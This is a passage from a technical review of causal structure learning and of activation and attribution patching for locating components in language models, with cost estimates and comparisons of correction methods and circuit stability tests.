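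Leaving a true parent out of the candidates makes the correct graph impossible to find. On simulated data with 20 variables and 200 observations, the best possible choice of 12 candidate parents per variable kept 90% of the posterior on average, and a greedy method for choosing them came close. The largest test used 107 gene-expression variables with 15 candidates each and ran for up to 12 hours. Viinikka and colleagues expected several hundred variables to be within reach.

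Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling*, made the one-arrow sampler much faster. On a large network, the sampler rejects nearly every proposed change, so their program, Gibby, calculates how long the sampler would stay at the same graph and skips ahead. On a network with 441 variables, Gibby simulated 582 million steps a second, almost 200 times as many as the older program. At that rate, a trillion steps take about half an hour.

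Gibby also makes larger moves that replace all of a variable's parents at once. On small networks, its estimates approached the exact probabilities of the arrows. According to Nikzad and colleagues, exact calculation is feasible only for up to about 20 variables. On two larger networks, with 56 and 223 variables, five separate runs of Gibby behaved alike, while runs of a competing sampler often got stuck in different places. DAG-GFlowNet, which trains a neural network to build graphs one arrow at a time, was unreliable even on small networks.

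Twenty variables are more than enough for five concepts and an answer. If loops are ruled out, an exact posterior would add almost nothing to the computation needed for the concept graphs. But successive texts in a chain differ by only one edit, so a standard posterior, which assumes independent observations, would be overconfident unless the researcher corrected for the dependence.

Even a correct calculation can give high confidence in a graph for the wrong reason. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same independences, so data can't distinguish them without interventions or further assumptions. In *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation*, Nazari, Arashi and Sadeghkhani (2026) found that their scoring rule still favoured some of these graphs over others, by a factor of up to e²⁹, or about four trillion. They warn that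 such preferences come partly from how they set up the model and its prior.

Interventions can determine the direction of an arrow in a causal graph, but algorithms don't always use them well. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* describes a benchmark with real experiments on genes in single cells. At first, established methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them, but newer methods outperformed both.

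### Asking questions of a finished graph

A Bayesian network can be hard to use even after someone has learned it. Suppose a user wants the probability of D in the chain A → B → C → D. Variable elimination sums out one variable at a time:

P(D) = Σ_C P(D | C) Σ_B P(C | B) Σ_A P(B | A) P(A)

If each variable has 20 values, the full table of combinations has 160,000 entries, but this calculation never needs a table with more than 400.

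In a more tangled graph, removing one variable can force many others to share a table. The graph's treewidth measures this as the number of variables in the largest table, minus one, under the best order of elimination. With yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, the largest table has 2^(w+1) entries. A chain of 1,024 such variables needs tables of only four entries, but a 32-by-32 grid of them needs a table with at least 8.6 billion.

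Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. One way to see why is to represent a logical formula as a network, with a coin flip for each basic statement and a final variable that is true when the formula is true. The final variable has a nonzero probability of being true only if some combination of truth values satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-hard.

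In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating a probability in a Bayesian network to within any fixed error below ½ is NP-hard when some variables have been observed. If a fast method existed, it could be used to find values that make a logical formula true, whenever such values exist. Someone could assume that the formula is true, estimate whether its first statement is more likely true or false, fix it at that value and go on to the next.

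The amount of computation also depends on the kind of question. To predict what happens after an intervention, a program can set the chosen variable and simulate the others in causal order. Ten thousand simulations estimate any probability with a typical error of at most 0.005, regardless of treewidth. Inferring the probable causes of an observed answer, however, can become intractable. Both kinds of question are easy to answer for the diagnosis graph because its five concepts and three diseases have only 98,304 combinations.

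### Continuous optimisation and faster search

NOTEARS, a method from 2018, replaces the search over separate graphs with a table W of arrow strengths, which it adjusts by following gradients. To rule out loops, it requires

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − n = 0

where W ∘ W squares each entry and tr adds up the diagonal. The exponential combines all powers of the table, and the diagonal of the kth power is positive if there is a loop of k arrows. The work for each step grows with the cube of n instead of exponentially. But the method can settle on a poor graph, and as Nazari and colleagues point out, methods of this kind normally return one graph and not a posterior.

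*Mapping and Advancing the Scalability–Accuracy Frontier of Nonlinear Causal Discovery* (Suhr, Xu and Vreeken, 2026) compared the main approaches on simulated data. SDCD, a newer continuous optimisation method, handled the largest problems but was much less accurate than TOPIC, which searches over orderings of the variables. More data closed only part of the gap in accuracy. The continuous methods also did not reliably score the true graph above random ones, so faster optimisation would not fix their inaccuracy.

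TOPIC took 12.5 hours for 800 variables and couldn't finish 1,600 in a day. It spends most of its time fitting curves that predict one variable from a few others, and many of these fits use the same data. Suhr and colleagues' method, SPADE, calculates the shared quantities once and reuses them. With n variables, N observations and few parents per variable, this reduces the work from N × n³ to N × n² + n³, which is about 700 times less work for 1,000 variables and 2,500 observations. The faster version of SPADE took 99 seconds for 800 variables and finished 1,600 in minutes.

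SPADE was also more accurate than TOPIC, because it uses a different scoring function. Across simulations with 20 or 50 variables, one version of SPADE had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for TOPIC. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. On measurements from a physical apparatus with a known causal graph, SPADE's F1 score was only 0.50. SDCD scored 0.49 there but took 520 seconds, compared with one second for SPADE.

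### More chips

Independence tests are easy to spread over many processors, because tests with sets of the same size don't depend on one another. Suppose each test takes 200 operations, which is plausible for linear relationships, and the example's chip runs at full speed. For 1,024 variables, the worst case would take:

| Largest set of known variables | Time on one chip |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 seconds |
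| 3 | 47 seconds |
| 4 | 3.3 hours |
| 5 | 28 days |

A thousand chips would cut the 28 days to about 40 minutes, but sets of six variables would still take them nearly five days. So a thousandfold increase in hardware allows only about one more variable in each set. Real chips would be slower on so many tiny calculations, and tests for nonlinear relationships take far more computation.

Parallel search works best when the true graph has few arrows. In 2017, Joseph Ramsey and colleagues used a parallel greedy search to recover most of a graph with a million variables. The relationships were linear, and each variable had only two connections on average.

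### Amortised discovery

Amortised discovery trains a network once to predict causal graphs, as AVICI does. *CauScale* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this approach faster by compressing the data as it passes through the network. For 1,000 variables, CauScale took 0.83 seconds, AVICI 3.3 seconds and NOTEARS about three hours. AVICI ran out of memory on simulated gene data with 100 variables and 20,000 observations, while CauScale handled 200 variables.

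These times exclude training, and accuracy depends on how closely the new data resemble the simulations. With 100 variables and linear relationships, which were included in its training data, CauScale's average precision was 99.6%. Average precision is 100% when every true arrow ranks above every false one. It fell to 50.3% for polynomial relationships, which were not in the training data.

Suhr and colleagues' tests were even less favourable. CauScale's F1 score was 0.54 on their simulations and 0.27 on the physical apparatus, and its accuracy on the large simulations fell as they added more data. This may be partly because CauScale's training data included interventions, whereas their large simulations contained only observations.

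CauScale gives a probability for each arrow separately, so a user can't tell which arrows tend to occur together. It also doesn't prevent loops. On polynomial data with 1,000 variables, Peng and colleagues had to remove 103 arrows per graph to break the loops.

### From concepts to components

The table lists large tests of each method. The times come from different machines and data sets, so only large differences mean much.

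| Method | Variables | Time | Result | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viinikka and colleagues' sampler | 107 | 12 hours | sample of graphs | parents are mostly among K candidates |
| NOTEARS | 1,000 | 3 hours | one graph | effects have a chosen mathematical form |
| TOPIC | 800 | 12.5 hours | one graph | effects plus independent noise |
| SPADE | 800 | 99 seconds | one graph | the same, with few parents |
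| CauScale | 1,000 | 0.8 seconds | arrow probabilities | data resemble the simulations |

All of them also assume, at least in their basic form, that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. A concept graph could easily violate this, since five concepts are unlikely to cover everything in a text that influences the model.

The fastest methods could handle the 1,024 attention heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but not its 458,752 neurons. With ten curve segments per variable, SPADE would store 0.8 GB for the heads and 168 TB for the neurons. The 405-billion-parameter model's 16,128 heads would need about 208 GB.

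Collecting the data would be easy, because one forward pass records every component's activation, and 10,000 prompts take less than seven minutes. Meeting the methods' assumptions would be harder. SPADE and TOPIC rely on independent noise in each variable to work out the direction of the arrows, but a component's activation is normally an exact function of earlier activations. Independence tests can also miss a connection when two components cancel each other's effects.

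Researchers also have little reason to infer the direction of these arrows, since the order of the layers already determines it. To find out which connections matter for a particular output, they can change the components directly and measure the effect.

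## Finding the components that cause an output

Activation patching tests whether a component affects the output by changing it and running the model again. Because the researcher makes the change, the method needs no independence tests or assumptions about noise. It can show which attention heads or neurons produce a specific behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

### One patch, step by step

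In 2023, Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, illustrated the method with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right next word is "Mary". In a contrasting prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right word is "John". To test the heads, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and store every head's activation.
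2. Run it on the second prompt and record the score m = logit("Mary") − logit("John"). A logit is the raw number that the model gives to a possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities.
3. Run it on the second prompt again, but replace one head's activation with the value stored in step 1. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Record the new m. The change in m is the head's effect.
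5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other heads.

Suppose m is +3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. If patching one head raises m from −3 to −1, that head recovers a third of the difference.

The two prompts are almost the same, so components that detect English or predict that a name comes next behave alike in both, and patching them has no effect. This lets the researcher concentrate on how the model selects the name, but the experiment does not show how the model predicts that a name comes next.

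The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose the model answers "Mary" if head A or head B is working. Copying either head's activation from the first prompt into the second is enough to produce "Mary", so both heads look important. Copying one head's activation from the second prompt into the first disables only that head, and the other still produces "Mary", so neither looks important. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. GPT-2 Small also has backup heads, which become active when an earlier head stops working. The effect of patching a head can therefore be close to zero, even when measured exactly, although the model normally relies on that head.

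### The cost of a full sweep

Testing all 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter example on one 1,000-token prompt takes 41 seconds. Results from a single prompt can depend on its wording, so researchers usually average over many. Two hundred prompts take about 2.3 hours on one chip. A programmer could save roughly half of this time by reusing the outputs of the layers before each patch, which the patch doesn't affect.

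Testing smaller components takes much longer. The same model has 458,752 neurons, and testing them all takes 5.1 hours for one prompt and 42 days for 200. Each neuron also has a separate activation at every token, and testing each of these separately on one 1,000-token prompt takes about seven months. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion such activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt. At the example chip's speed, patching them all would take about 31 years.

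Because the patches are independent, 1,024 chips could finish the 200-prompt sweep of heads in eight seconds. A chip also runs more efficiently when it processes several patches of a short prompt together.

Researchers can also search in stages, first patching each head at all positions at once, then testing single positions only for the heads that had an effect. This can miss a head whose effects at two positions cancel out.

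### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one set of gradients. Write F(a) for the score m as a function of one component's activation a, with the rest of the model running as usual. Patching changes a to a + δ, where δ is the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts. If the change is small, F is nearly a straight line between the two points, and the first-order Taylor approximation gives

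F(a + δ) − F(a) ≈ ∇F(a) · δ

The left side is the effect that activation patching measures. The right side multiplies each entry of δ by the corresponding gradient and adds the results. If a head's output changes by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.3), the estimated effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

A single backward pass computes the gradients for every activation in the model, so the method needs two forward passes, to find δ, and one backward pass, to find ∇F. In the example, these take 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.16 seconds, about 1/256 of the time for the exact sweep of the heads. Two hundred prompts take 32 seconds. The same 0.16 seconds per prompt also covers all the neurons at every token, because the remaining multiplications take negligible time.

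Nanda recommends using the estimates to choose components for exact testing. Testing the top 100 heads takes another four seconds and removes most false alarms. But components with low estimates are never tested, so missing a component is a bigger problem than overestimating one.

In GPT-2 Small, the estimates worked well for the outputs of heads and most layers. They worked badly for the first MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes each token separately) and for the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, so a straight line approximates its effect poorly.

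*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) applied the same approximation to the connections between components. The method used two forward passes and one backward pass, and was better at finding circuits than the existing automated methods, which relied on activation patching. However, a good ranking of single connections doesn't identify the smallest circuit, which can be NP-hard to find.

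### Two ways to miss a component

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components.

One source of error in gradient estimates is saturation. Attention heads assign weights to earlier tokens, and a weight close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to a small change in the attention scores. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the first token's score minus the second's. At x = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. A patch that moves x to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but the gradient estimate of the drop is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03.

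The estimate can also be far off when a head's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a head might raise the score by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues deal with saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less time than two extra forward passes. They deal with cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. The repeated passes take about 2.6 seconds for the 32-layer example model, or half that if the program reuses intermediate results.

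The researchers tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, such as patching random groups. With the two fixes, the method missed even fewer components. The second fix helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

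Patching random groups can still help check the final list. The researchers set aside the components with the highest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest. If one of the remaining components had a large effect, the average score would differ between subsets that contain it and subsets that don't. A statistical test uses this difference to set an upper limit on the largest effect the search could have missed. The test assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up.

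### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. That method, described in the section on sampling whole networks, passes an output score back through the layers. Its rules treat some quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the factor by which the model rescales its activations in each layer. Holding them constant removes some of the noise in the gradients, and relevance patching still takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

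The table shows the correlation between estimated and exact effects on 100 name-completion prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates are proportional to the exact effects.

| Model and component | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP outputs | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.01 | 0.96 |
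| Gemma2-2B, residual stream | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2-7B, attention outputs | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-7B, MLP outputs | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.23 | 0.55 |

The improvement is very large for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. But in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the true effects. The rules must also suit each model's design, so someone has to choose them again for a new architecture.

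### Integrated gradients

Another way to handle a curved function is to measure its slope at several points. Integrated gradients moves the activation from a to a + δ in S steps, computes the gradient at each point and averages the results. When applied to one head at a time, it approaches that head's exact effect as S grows, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

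This doesn't make it a good substitute for activation patching. With S = 10, each head needs ten forward and ten backward passes, which take 1.2 seconds in the example. Running it on all 1,024 heads takes about 20 minutes per prompt, 30 times as long as measuring their effects exactly with patching.

A version that moves all the components together uses much less compute. It takes ten forward and ten backward passes for the whole model, or 1.2 seconds per prompt, however many components there are. But its scores mix each component's own effect with its interactions with the others, so they measure something different from the effect of patching one head.

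### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate the largest part of the error directly. If Δ is the true effect and Δ̂ = ∇F · δ is the estimate, then

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is again the Hessian, but here it measures the score's curvature with respect to one component's activation instead of the model's weights. Φ is the remainder, which shrinks with the cube of δ's size if the curvature changes smoothly.

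The reliability score compares the curvature term to the estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score near 0 means the correction is small, while a score near 1 means it is as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it. In the saturation example, the curvature term is about −0.18 and the original estimate is −0.03, so R is 6, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable.

The program doesn't need to build H. It computes the gradient g = ∇F, then differentiates the single number g · δ, which gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. Multiplying this by δ gives the term in the formula. The correction adds half of it to the estimate:

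corrected estimate = Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

For large changes, one correction isn't enough. In the saturation example, it gives −0.21 instead of −0.995. Zhang and Wang therefore divide δ into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each. Their upper bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K². With five steps, the estimate in the example is −0.991.

The calculation has to include the whole network downstream of the patch. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of this downstream network was typically 2 to 66 times larger than that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the activation function's curvature for the correction raised the error above 750%.

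### How much the correction helps

The researchers tested five model families on three tasks: name completion, completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year, and completing factual statements. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "One step" and "five steps" refer to the curvature correction, and the last column is integrated gradients run separately for each head with ten points.

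| Task and model | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Years, GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Years, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
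| Years, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

Five steps reduced the error on name completion by 82% for Llama-3.1-8B, but reduced the error on factual statements much less. For Pythia-410M, one step increased the error on names because the change was too large for a single correction.

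Some of the remaining error probably has another cause. Integrated gradients should get closer to the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on names, its error for Pythia-410M was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Rounding errors could explain this, as could a mismatch between the interventions used in the estimate and the exact measurement, and adding points wouldn't fix either problem.

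The correction also helps identify the heads with the largest effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect on name completion but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. On the task with years, the corrected estimates identified 83% of GPT-2's true top five heads, up from 70%.

The reliability score flags most bad estimates but also gives many false alarms. For Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had estimates that inaccurate.

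### What the correction costs

The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the models with at least 8 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days. Their estimate is for the version that treats each head separately; the version that moves all the components together takes less compute.

Exact activation patching, which takes one forward pass per head, is a more relevant comparison. If ten forward and ten backward passes per head take 25 GPU-days, exact patching should take about 20 GPU-hours, which is within the range for the correction. So these figures don't show that the correction is faster than exact patching for attention heads.

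It's also unclear how many Hessian-vector products the correction needs. Zhang and Wang describe a single product that covers every head in two backward passes. But if the changes to all the heads go into one product, each head's result includes its interactions with the other heads as well as its own curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) measured these interactions in Qwen3-8B. With all 1,152 heads included, the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times that of its own curvature.

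Separate Hessian-vector products avoid the interactions but take longer. If each needs one forward and two backward passes, 1,024 of them take about three and a half minutes in the example, compared with 41 seconds for exact patching. The measured difference was larger in Qwen3-8B, where one product took as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because the chip processed the measurements in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

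Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components with high reliability scores. On name completion with GPT-2, this gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. However, computing the reliability score already requires the Hessian-vector product, after which the one-step correction takes no further passes. Being selective therefore saves computation only if the score comes from an approximation that takes less computation or the correction uses several steps. The benefit also varies by model. In three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% to 19% of the components, and correcting these reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

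### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the October paper, uses exact patches to correct the estimates for components it hasn't patched. It relies on two patterns in the errors of these estimates. On a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign. Across prompts of the same kind, each component's error tends to be similar.

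For a single prompt, the program has a budget of 256 exact patches per layer:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in the layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and pick eight at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and find the median error of their estimates.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.
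5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that remains unpatched.

For example, if the true effects of the 64 neurons are typically 0.002 higher than the estimates, the program adds 0.002 to the estimate for each unpatched neuron. The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors.

The sample has to represent the whole layer. When the researchers instead computed the median from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

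Guided-AP was tested on name completion, factual statements and subject–verb agreement. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, its average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of a method that computes exact patches for the largest estimates in the same amount of time and leaves the others uncorrected. Its error was a third to a half lower than that of plain attribution patching.

The table compares the methods on name completion in Gemma-2-9B. The error is the total error across all neurons as a percentage of their total true effect, so it isn't comparable to the percentages in the previous table. Apart from attribution patching and exact patching of every neuron, each method measured or corrected only a few hundred neurons.

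| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step curvature correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step curvature correction | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.31% | 74 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

The five-step correction for 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. Exact values for those 256 would still have left most of the error, because it was spread over the other neurons.

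With the same budget, Guided-AP also reduced the error in larger models, by 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time on exact patches. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons per layer, so the program measured only 1% of them. Exact patches alone took 6 to 15 times as long to reach the same accuracy. These tests used three layers and only 10 to 40 prompts per task.

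When the researchers calculated the reference scores more precisely, Guided-AP's advantage fell to 10–23% in Gemma-2-9B and 8–14% in Qwen3-32B.

Guided-AP and the simpler use of exact patches both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Guided-AP is more useful when a researcher needs accurate effects for the whole layer. Even then, the best method depends on the task. With a target error of at most 1%, Guided-AP was about eight times faster on name completion, but exact patches of 32 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement and took a third of the time. On factual statements, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

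### When learning from earlier prompts pays off

To study many similar prompts, Zhang and colleagues learned a separate correction for each component. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and calculated the average error in each head's estimates. They then added these errors to the heads' average estimates on 100 new prompts, without measuring those exactly.

On factual statements, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% in one model and 79% in the other (Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), compared with plain attribution patching. The 1,600 measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, so most of the improvement came from correcting a small number of large errors.

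Learning the corrections takes a fixed amount of time regardless of the number of prompts, so a fair comparison has to allow the alternative the same amount of time for exact patches. Setup took between 384 and 1,050 seconds per task and model, including loading the model. Suppose setup takes 600 seconds and an exact patch takes 0.009 seconds, as one did for factual statements in Qwen3-8B. In a study of 100 prompts, the setup time would be enough for about 670 exact patches per prompt, which would cover more than half of the model's 1,152 heads. In a study of 10,000 prompts, it would be enough for only about seven patches per prompt.

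Where the correction reduced the error of the average effects, Zhang and colleagues projected that it would save as much computation as it required after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. They also used the learned errors to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt. At the smallest budget, where this helped at all, it took 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to save as much computation as it required. For studies of 100 prompts, patching the largest estimates exactly was always better.

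A learned correction can also make the estimates worse. It helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true average error. If a head's estimate is 0.10 too low on average, adding 0.15 reduces the average error to 0.05, but adding 0.25 increases it to 0.15.

On name completion in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correction raised the error of the average effects by 52%. This was probably because the program had measured heads on the prompts where their estimated effects were largest, and the errors on those prompts weren't typical of other prompts. Random sampling would reduce this bias but leave fewer measurements for the heads with the largest errors. On subject–verb agreement, the correction did not clearly improve the averages.

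### A robot model in which the estimates failed

The accuracy of attribution patching can differ greatly between models of the same type. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They changed the instructions by swapping "left" and "right", replacing words with synonyms, naming objects that weren't there or deleting the text. They then used patching to see which layers responded.

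The researchers ran attribution patching on 10,000 moments from recorded robot tasks and checked the estimates for some layers with exact patches. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5 it was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Instructions with reversed directions caused some of the worst errors in π0.5. In several layers, the estimated effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were between −0.05 and −0.35, so the estimates had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small in magnitude. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

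Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the instruction pushes some layers past a threshold, which a straight-line estimate can't capture. The two models also combine language with movement in different ways, but they differ in too many other respects for the study to show whether that matters.

A small exact test would have revealed the problem before the full study. Patching 20 layers on 100 examples takes 2,000 extra runs for each type of changed instruction, compared with 200,000 for all 10,000 examples.

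## Testing whether a circuit is stable

Patching produces a list of important heads for one set of prompts. The same search on 200 different prompts might produce a different list, and a researcher who ran it only once wouldn't know. Researchers usually check this by repeating the search on varied data, which multiplies the computation by the number of repetitions.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap is a statistical method that makes new data sets out of an existing one. A program draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. It searches for a circuit using this set, then repeats the procedure, typically 100 times. If a head appears in 98 of the 100 circuits, its inclusion hardly depends on the choice of prompts, but if it appears in only 55, its inclusion depends heavily on that choice.

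Researchers often compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts that appear in either. If two circuits have ten heads each and share eight, they contain 12 different heads in total, so their index is 8/12, or about 0.67.

In the 8-billion-parameter example, one search over 200 prompts takes 32 seconds by attribution patching and 2.3 hours by exact patching. Repeating the search a hundred times takes about 53 minutes by attribution patching and 9.5 days by exact patching.

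Most of this work is unnecessary, because a head's effect on a given prompt is the same in every resample. The program can measure each effect once and store it in a 0.4 MB table of 200 × 1,024 scores. For each resample, it then only has to average the rows for the prompts in that resample. A hundred resamples take about 20 million additions, roughly a millionth of the work in one forward pass, so the total time falls from 9.5 days back to 2.3 hours.

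Stored scores don't help when each step of the search depends on earlier steps. ACDC, an automated search method, tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a contrasting prompt, and permanently removes the connection if the output barely changes. The effect of each connection therefore depends on which others ACDC has already removed, and a new set of prompts requires a new search. With any search method, new prompts, paraphrases and different contrasting prompts also require new runs of the model.

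In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The full pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly ten per circuit. At that rate, 100 repetitions for one model and one task would take about 41 days on a single GPU.

Switching to a method with reusable scores may not be a good solution. Makou and colleagues also tried EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients at several points. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

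### How much do circuits change?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied the bootstrap to EAP-IG in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. For each combination of model and task, they resampled the prompts 100 times and ran the full search each time. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits.

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
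|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Completing a year | not given | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The overall average was 0.56, which means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations reached it.

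Many of the Llama circuits were also poor explanations. On name completion and subject–verb agreement, their answers differed from the full model's on 66% to 80% of prompts. In a separate comparison of search settings, the Instruct model's name-completion circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, so replacing one or two changes the index a lot. The low figures may therefore reflect failed searches more than the stability of a good circuit.

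Circuits from freshly generated data sets overlapped more, with an average index of 0.79. This is surprising, because a bootstrap sample is normally closer to the original data than a fresh sample is. The error of the Llama 3.2 1B circuits on name completion also fell from 66% to 15%, so the two tests probably differed in other ways besides the resampling.

To find the source of the instability, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. This takes two forward passes per connection and prompt, or 6.5 million for 100 prompts. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean, so an average over 200 prompts would have a typical error of about 3.5%. For estimates from attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the error would be more than 7%.

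Errors of this size matter mostly near the cutoff. If a search keeps the 20 strongest connections and the 20th and 21st differ by 1%, a small change in the prompts can easily swap them. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a filter for such cases, which keeps a connection only if a confidence interval for its score lies entirely on one side of a threshold. The interval is

μ ± 1.96 × σ/√B

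where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the connection's average score over B resamples. But σ by itself already measures the uncertainty that comes from having few prompts. Dividing it by √B makes the interval ten times too narrow when B is 100, and resampling the same prompts more often would narrow it further without adding any information.

The search settings can matter more than the prompts. Méloux and colleagues varied the settings and the data together to produce 330 circuits for completing years in GPT-2 Small. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

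### Different circuits that do the same job

Circuits that overlap little can still work the same way. In a task from Makou and colleagues, the model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must continue with "D". Makou and colleagues built separate data sets from rarer and more common words, and searched for a circuit three times on each data set, using new sequences each time.

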